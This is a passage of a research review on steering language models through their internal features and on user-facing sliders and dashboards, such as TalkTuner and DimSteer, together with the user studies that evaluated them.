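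Readability didn't predict how much an autoencoder gained from this selection (τ = −0.069). Wang and colleagues conclude that the link between readability and steering disappears among the most effective features. Their test doesn't quite establish this, because it used the percentage gain instead of the final score. An autoencoder that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, even if its selected features are still the best. The study also compared whole autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether the more clearly labeled of two sliders will work better.

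A feature's readability score measures how well its label predicts what activates the feature, but the score only weakly predicts what will happen when someone turns the feature up. This fits Kulkarni and colleagues' finding that few features both matched a named concept and steered the model well.

### Why finding a fact doesn't show where to edit it

A similar problem arises when researchers edit a model's weights to change a fact. A seemingly sensible approach is to find the layer that stores the fact and edit that layer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on 652 facts learned by GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

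To locate a fact, they used a method called causal tracing. GPT-J completed "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. When the researchers added noise to the words "Space Needle", the probability fell to 0.001. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the lost probability returned:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

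If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5. A large effect suggests that the restored layers carry information about the fact.

The researchers then used ROME, an editing method that changes one layer's weights, to make the model give a false answer. They measured success as the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability:

edit success = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

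Tracing was a poor guide to where to edit, because edits generally worked no better at layers with larger tracing effects. At ROME's usual layer, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

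ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But this can't fully account for the result, because tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation, even with other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers have added to the running vector. In their words, "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the researchers found where the model normally stores the fact. The same caution applies to using interventions to confirm an attribution graph, although correctly predicting several specific changes supports a graph more strongly than a single successful edit does.

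The study covered short English statements and two older models, and it changed weights instead of activations. Later steering experiments still suggest a similar gap between detecting something and controlling it. Arad and colleagues' input features detect words reliably but steer badly. *AxBench* also tested autoencoder features chosen for how well they detected each concept. In the larger Gemma model, their steering scores were 0.186 at layer 20 and 0.143 at layer 31, almost the same as the original features' 0.191 and 0.140.

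A feature's attribution, meaning its estimated contribution to the output, may be a better guide to the effect of adjusting it than its activation. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* notes that in Anthropic's earlier work on Claude 3 Sonnet, the effect of switching off a feature correlated much more closely with its attribution than with its activation. A display that lists the most active features may therefore leave out the ones that would change the answer if adjusted.

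## Sliders and dashboards for chatbot users

In most steering experiments, such as *AxBench*, researchers choose the feature and the strength, and another language model judges the result. A few studies have instead given users the controls and let them decide what to change and when to stop. In YourNews, students rated the version with an editable profile about as highly as the version with a hidden profile, although the editable version gave worse recommendations. Studies of newer controls therefore need to measure users' opinions and the results of their edits separately.

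### A dashboard of the chatbot's guesses about its user

A chatbot may answer the same question differently depending on who seems to be asking. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a chat window with a panel that shows the chatbot's current guess about the user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status (roughly, income level), with a confidence percentage for each. The user can "pin" an attribute, for example by setting "male" to 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer. The chatbot is LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta.

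The guesses come from linear probes. To train them, Chen and colleagues needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew, so they had two language models generate 13,900 conversations, each with an imaginary user who had one assigned attribute, such as being over 64. They then used GPT-4 to classify the attribute from the text. Its answers matched the assigned value in 88% of the conversations for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it often couldn't determine a user's education.

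TalkTuner uses one set of probes to read the attributes and another to change them. To train a reading probe, the researchers add an unfinished sentence to the conversation, "I think the age of this user is", and use the activations at its last token. Those activations should contain the information in an accessible form because the model is about to name an age. The researchers train a control probe on the activations at the end of the user's own message, when the model is about to deal with the request. Chen and colleagues suggest that control probes give better control because they draw on the many tasks that users bring, rather than only the task of naming an attribute.

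To compare them, the researchers wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the model towards two contrasting users, for example a woman and a man, by adding the probe's direction in ten middle and later layers. GPT-4 then tried to match each answer to the right user, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly. The table also shows how accurately each probe read the attributes in invented conversations kept out of training.

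| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful edits, control probe | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| Successful edits, reading probe | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Correct readings, control probe | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Correct readings, reading probe | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |

The differences are small (for gender, the gap in successful edits is four questions), but they go the same way for all four attributes. They also fit evidence from autoencoders that the features that best detect something are often not the best ones for controlling it.

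An edit counts as successful if GPT-4 can identify the type of user the answer was meant for, regardless of what else changes in the answer. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the user's socioeconomic status was set to low, it said there were no direct flights. An edit like this could pass the test while giving the traveller false information.

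### What people discovered with TalkTuner

Chen and colleagues tried the system with 19 people, 16 of them students or researchers. The participants asked for advice on an outfit for a party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They did one task with an ordinary chat window, another with the panel added, and a third with both the panel and its controls.

After six turns of conversation, the panel's guesses about age, gender and education were correct 78% of the time on average. The researchers did not ask about participants' socioeconomic status, so they couldn't score the guesses about it. Averaged over all turns, including the early ones when the chatbot had little information about the user, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. The study included only eight men and 11 women, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

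These figures measure whether the panel was right about the person, not whether it was faithful to the model. If the model has mistaken a man for a woman, a faithful panel should show "female". This happened to one man, who kept getting suggestions for dresses. The researchers saw several cases in which the panel was wrong about the user but consistent with the chatbot's answers. These are some of the better evidence that the panel reflected the model, though the researchers didn't count how often the panel and the answers disagreed.

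Nearly half of the participants used the controls to uncover biased answers. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot cut the trip to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status to low. Three people got longer and more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. A woman who got better answers this way said it made her sad that the best settings didn't match her real profile. Her edit didn't change how the model treated other women.

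The controls helped users find the shortened trip, which Chen and colleagues had not anticipated. But pinning an attribute adds a fixed push to the activations, which may be stronger than anything an ordinary conversation produces. A rewritten answer can also differ by chance. To confirm the bias, researchers would need to compare many unsteered conversations with users who give signs of a low income and users who don't.

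The participants liked the system, rating their wish to see the chatbot's guesses at an average of 6.1 on a seven-point scale and their wish to use the controls at 6.0. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to whether it had guessed their attributes correctly, although a correct guess about someone's age is little evidence that a travel plan is sound.

Five participants said they felt uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's guesses about them, and seven worried about privacy, including the use of their details for targeted advertising. One said that a poor person might find it unpleasant to have to set their own status to "low". Others preferred seeing the guesses to having them hidden, because they could at least correct them.

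People may want to do more than correct a model's inferences. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) examined how people reacted to inferences that a language model had drawn from their own ChatGPT histories. Their views depended on what an inference was about, how the system had reached it, whether the platform kept it and where the platform might send it. Depending on the stage of this process, people wanted to prevent an inference, correct it or restrict its use. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes Latent Mirror, an extension of TalkTuner that would also show the evidence behind an inference. If the model had inferred that a user had a chronic illness, for example, the user might see that the inference rested on a symptom mentioned once in passing.

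### Sliders made from a model's own drafts

TalkTuner's developers chose the four attributes in advance. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, describe a writing tool that looks for new sliders each time someone makes a request. It works as follows:

1. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, writes 30 drafts in response to the same request.
2. For each draft, the software takes the activation vectors at layer 21 and averages them over all the tokens, so that every draft becomes a single vector.
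3. Principal component analysis finds the three directions along which these 30 vectors vary most.
4. A second language model compares drafts from the two ends of each direction and gives the difference a label of one or two words. If the label fits the negative end better, the software reverses the direction, so that moving a slider to the right always means more of the labelled property.
5. If two labels share four letters in a row, as "vivid" and "vividness" do, the software keeps only the direction that accounts for more of the variation.

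For an urgent message about a software crash, the system produced sliders for urgency, formality and directness. Some labels are less helpful, such as "Tone" on a slider for a message congratulating a team, because a user can't tell from it what will happen at either end. Users can also name their own property, and the system builds a direction for it from contrasting descriptions.

The sliders change the running vector h at layer 21 while the model writes:

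h′ = h + ‖h‖ Σ αₖvₖ

Each vₖ is a direction of length 1, and αₖ is the position of its slider, from −1.5 to 1.5. Unlike ordinary steering, the formula multiplies the added vector by ‖h‖, the length of the vector being steered. Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the direction is (1, 0). A slider at 0.5 adds 2.5 to the first entry and gives (5.5, 4). For a vector twice as long, (6, 8), the same setting adds 5 and gives (11, 8). This is twice the first result, so the setting has the same relative effect on both vectors.

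This scaling makes slider positions more comparable across tokens and requests, but the changes can still be large. At either end of the slider, the push is 1.5 times as long as the vector. Mallavarapu and Gu chose this limit after trying strengths up to 3 and checking whether the text stayed fluent and on task.

Principal component analysis also finds large differences rather than separate concepts. If the model's more formal drafts are also usually longer, a single direction may capture both, and a slider labelled "Formality" would then change the length too. Mallavarapu and Gu therefore treat each slider as a hypothesis for the user to test.

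### Less effort, with no clear gain in results

In the main study, 16 people who regularly used AI for writing revised the same five texts with DimSteer and with an ordinary chat window, and half of them started with DimSteer. Both tools used the same model, and participants worked on each text until they were satisfied. The ratings in the table are medians on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Chat window | DimSteer |
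|---|---|---|
| Average time per text | 5.72 minutes | 3.22 minutes |
| Median number of changes per text | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Mental demand | 5 | 2 |
| Effort | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration | 5 | 2 |
| Success, as judged by the participant | 6 | 6 |

All 16 participants found DimSteer less mentally demanding and less frustrating, and all were faster with it, even though they typically made more changes.

The evidence about the quality of the texts is much weaker. How successful people thought they had been did not differ reliably (p = 0.513), though a sample of 16 could easily miss a modest difference, and nobody else judged the texts. People may have reached an equally good text sooner, or they may have stopped sooner because a few sliders gave them less to try. Mallavarapu and Gu recommend that future studies have judges rate the texts without knowing which tool produced them.

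Participants also rated how far they agreed that moving a slider left everything except the labelled property alone. The median answer was 4.5, which was not reliably above the neutral midpoint of 4 (p = 0.074), and individual answers varied from 3 to 7. Participants agreed more clearly that the labels described the changes accurately (median 5). The two results are compatible because an accurate label can still omit a side effect. Both ratings are impressions, however, and a reader comparing two versions of a text may miss a small factual change.

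Fourteen of the 16 participants said DimSteer took less effort than the chat window, but only nine felt more in control with it, and they split eight to eight on which tool they would rather use for their own writing. Those who preferred the chat window valued being able to explain exactly what they wanted. The study may understate DimSteer's appeal, because the researchers asked people to rely on the sliders, while the full version also accepts written instructions. Several participants asked for that combination.

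DimSteer's most distinctive benefit may be that it suggests changes. All 16 participants agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted to make, and 15 said they wouldn't have thought to ask for those changes in a prompt. One participant wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable but couldn't find the word for it until a slider labelled "Dissonance" appeared.

An ordinary chatbot can also suggest properties to adjust, so Mallavarapu and Gu asked eight other people to compare DimSteer's labels with ones from GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model. Without knowing which system had produced each set, they preferred DimSteer's in 21 of 32 comparisons. When judging labels individually, they rated 81% of DimSteer's and 84% of Luna's as useful, but they more often found DimSteer's both useful and unexpected (29% against 17%). They saw only the labels, so the comparison doesn't show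 which sliders would have worked better.

### Choosing from thousands of features

DimSteer starts with at most three sliders, and users can add more, but an interface based on a sparse autoencoder has thousands of features to choose from. The interpretability company Goodfire faced this problem in a public preview in September 2024. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) describes the preview, which combined a chat window for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with adjustable features from the model's 19th layer.

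To suggest features, the software starts from a token in the chatbot's reply and estimates how much each feature contributed to

score of the chosen token − average score of all possible tokens

Subtracting the average prevents the list from filling up with features that raise the score of every word. The software then adds up each feature's contributions over all the tokens so far and shows the features with the largest totals, ranking them by attribution instead of activation.

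Users could set a feature anywhere between the highest value recorded for it and the negative of that value. The autoencoder never produces negative values, but a negative setting can block a feature. McGrath and colleagues noticed that some features were easy to control, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Strengthening a behaviour usually took one feature, but suppressing it often took several, partly because the dictionary contained near-duplicates.

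Automated labels were also weakest for many of the most influential features. These features often activated on punctuation or on the special markers that structure a chat, and their labels tended to describe the punctuation instead of the information the model had stored there. These observations come from the developers' own use of the tool, not from a user study.

*Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs*, a 2025 design project, aimed to make such controls usable by laypeople. The designers thought that existing interfaces overwhelmed people with choices of what to ask and which features to adjust. In user tests, they found that the most valuable use for laypeople was creating a persona, a version of the chatbot with a character suited to a particular purpose. They simplified the controls around this use and let people compare responses to learn what steering does.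 The project provides better evidence of what people want from steering than of whether their edits had the intended effect.

The project used Ember, the platform that Goodfire launched after the preview. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* argues that a slider can do things a prompt can't, such as making replies slightly more concise without a new set of instructions. Its chart plots average reply length against the strength of steering for conciseness, but length alone doesn't show whether the shorter replies were still good answers. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a week-long outside test in January 2025, concluded that prompting was still the cheapest and most reliable control. By February 2026, Goodfire had deprecated both the demo interface and the service that let other software use its features.

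### Studies with a right answer

The DimSteer study could not measure whether people's choices were correct because it had no standard to compare them with. The TalkTuner study could check the panel against people's real attributes, but it had no correct answer for how people should use the controls.

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tested a display without sliders. They asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional support chatbot and predict how strongly it would show traits such as empathy and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree). The software scored each trait by projecting the activation vector at the last token of the instructions onto the trait's direction.

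After making their predictions, 42 participants saw the scores as a circular chart before chatting, and the other 38 did not. Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 analysable traits. They expected more honesty and empathy, and less sycophancy, than the scores showed.

The study compared people's expectations with the model's internal scores, not with the chatbot's behaviour. The researchers tested these scores using instructions written to express a trait at five levels. The levels explained 73–90% of the variation in the scores for five of the traits, including empathy, but only 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. The chart may therefore have corrected people's expectations about empathy while giving them a poor guide to whether the chatbot would invent facts.

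People who saw the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and were keen to use it again. But they did not revise their instructions more often, end up with measurably different chatbots or feel better able to predict unintended behaviour. The researchers didn't ask them to predict the scores for a new set of instructions, which would have shown whether they had learned anything from the chart.

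Participants who saw the chart trusted the chatbot more, rating their trust 5.60 out of 7 against 5.13 for the others (p = 0.042). This is weak evidence that the chart raised trust, because it was the only significant result among ten comparisons of questionnaire answers, and the change in trust over the session didn't differ reliably between the groups. If the chart raised trust without improving people's understanding, that would be a reason for caution.

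Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, came closer to a test of edits. Their 14 participants first stated their preferences on a scale from 1 to 10, for instance between budget and luxury gifts. They then used four versions of a chatbot, each for a different task, such as finding a gift or a restaurant. To measure the preference a reply expressed, the researchers compared it with reviews from the website Yelp:

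expressed preference = similarity to luxury reviews − similarity to budget reviews

The table shows how well the replies matched the preferences that people had stated, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

| Version | How the user sets the preference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | Moves a slider from −100 to 100 at any time | 0.46 |
| Calibration | Chooses between pairs of sample answers before the chat | 0.59 |
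| Learning | Chats normally while the system adjusts to complaints and praise | 0.26 |
| Prompt only | Describes the preference in words | 0.11 |

The slider result is encouraging because replies also became more luxurious or more frugal as people moved the slider (a correlation of 0.54). The calibration result is harder to credit to steering, because the chosen strength had almost no correlation with the replies (0.04). One participant wanted luxury gifts, but the calibration settled on a strong preference for budget ones, and the participant had to ask repeatedly for designer options. The good match at the end may be due in large part to written corrections like these.

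The prompt-only version was also a relatively weak baseline, as Bo and colleagues note, because it gave people no help expressing their preferences. The correlations include several replies from each of only 14 people, so they are less certain than if each reply had come from a different person.

Despite these differences, participants' satisfaction, sense of control and willingness to use the chatbot again did not vary significantly between versions. Everyone gave their highest rating for future use to one of the steered versions, but they disagreed about which. Some wanted a slider, while others preferred to let the system work out what they liked. One participant criticised the slider because a person and a chatbot may understand a word such as "luxury" differently. Calibration with sample answers partly avoids this problem.

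In *GANSlider*, a study of image generation, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) asked 138 people to turn a generated face into a target face using between one and ten sliders. The researchers had made each target by moving the same sliders by random amounts, so they knew the correct setting for each one. Each additional slider increased the number of actions by about 19%, and people's final settings were less accurate when they had more sliders. Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders at once.

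Chatbot users may want to adjust several sliders at once. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), people could adjust a chatbot's personality with only one slider at a time. They often asked to move several together, and they wanted feedback on the combined effect, which one participant found hard to imagine.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) used the same kind of task to test whether people understood a model's features. On two simple artificial datasets, people matched the target 75% and 83% of the time when each slider controlled one property, but only 15% and 34% of the time when the sliders mixed several properties. An easier test, in which people looked at examples and judged whether one feature was low, medium or high, did not clearly distinguish the two kinds of model. People could match the pictures by eye without working out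 what the feature meant.

Researchers could adapt the task to language models by generating a text with known slider settings and asking people to work out the settings. They could then ask people to predict how the same settings would change the response to a different request. This would test how well people understand the sliders without requiring anyone to judge which text is better written.

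### Checking and undoing an edit

If sliders have side effects, users need ways to notice them and go back. The designs differ in what they provide.

| Interface | Seeing what changed | Examples along the slider | Undoing the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TalkTuner | Rewrites the answer and marks changed guesses | None | Unpin the attribute |
| DimSteer | Highlights added, deleted and altered text | Drafts from both ends | Reset button |
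| Steerable Chatbots, slider version | New replies appear below the old ones | None | Move the slider back |
| GANSlider, version with previews | Shows the current face beside the target | Five faces along each slider | Move the slider back |

Comparing the text before and after an edit can reveal effects that a slider's label and position don't show. EasySteer, a tool by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), displays the original and steered replies side by side on its web page. In their example, a user asks the chatbot to comfort someone whose dog has died. With a happiness direction turned up, the reply calls the loss of a pet a joyful occasion.

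In the DimSteer study, 13 of the 16 participants opened the highlighted comparison while working with sliders, and nine kept it open throughout. The comparison covers only the current text, so it can't show what the same setting would do to another request. If the model writes each version with some randomness, the comparison will also mix chance differences with the slider's effects. Showing two unsteered versions as well would help users judge how much the text varies without steering.

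Examples from both ends of a slider can clarify a vague label such as "Tone". DimSteer, however, takes its examples from the original 30 drafts, which the model wrote without steering. These examples show the difference between drafts that the slider was based on, but moving the slider may have a different effect, especially near the ends of its range. GANSlider avoids this problem by generating its previews with the slider's actual settings, and it updates all of them whenever the user moves any slider.

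The GANSlider previews reduced the number of actions by about 17% and made people less likely to move a slider past its target, but Dang and colleagues found no evidence that people finished faster or more accurately. Among the 51 people who commented on the two designs, 37% preferred the previews and 8% preferred plain sliders. When asked separately about improvements, people most often requested labels, and some wanted a button to reset or undo their changes.

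Undoing an edit is simple when the user is revising one text, because the software can return to the unsteered draft. In a conversation, moving a slider back to zero stops the steering, but the earlier steered replies remain part of the input for the chatbot's next reply. A recommendation for an expensive restaurant could therefore keep influencing the chat after the user has reset a luxury slider. The system that Karny and colleagues tested avoids a similar problem by clearing the chat whenever the user changes the chatbot's instructions, but this also deletes everything else in the conversation.
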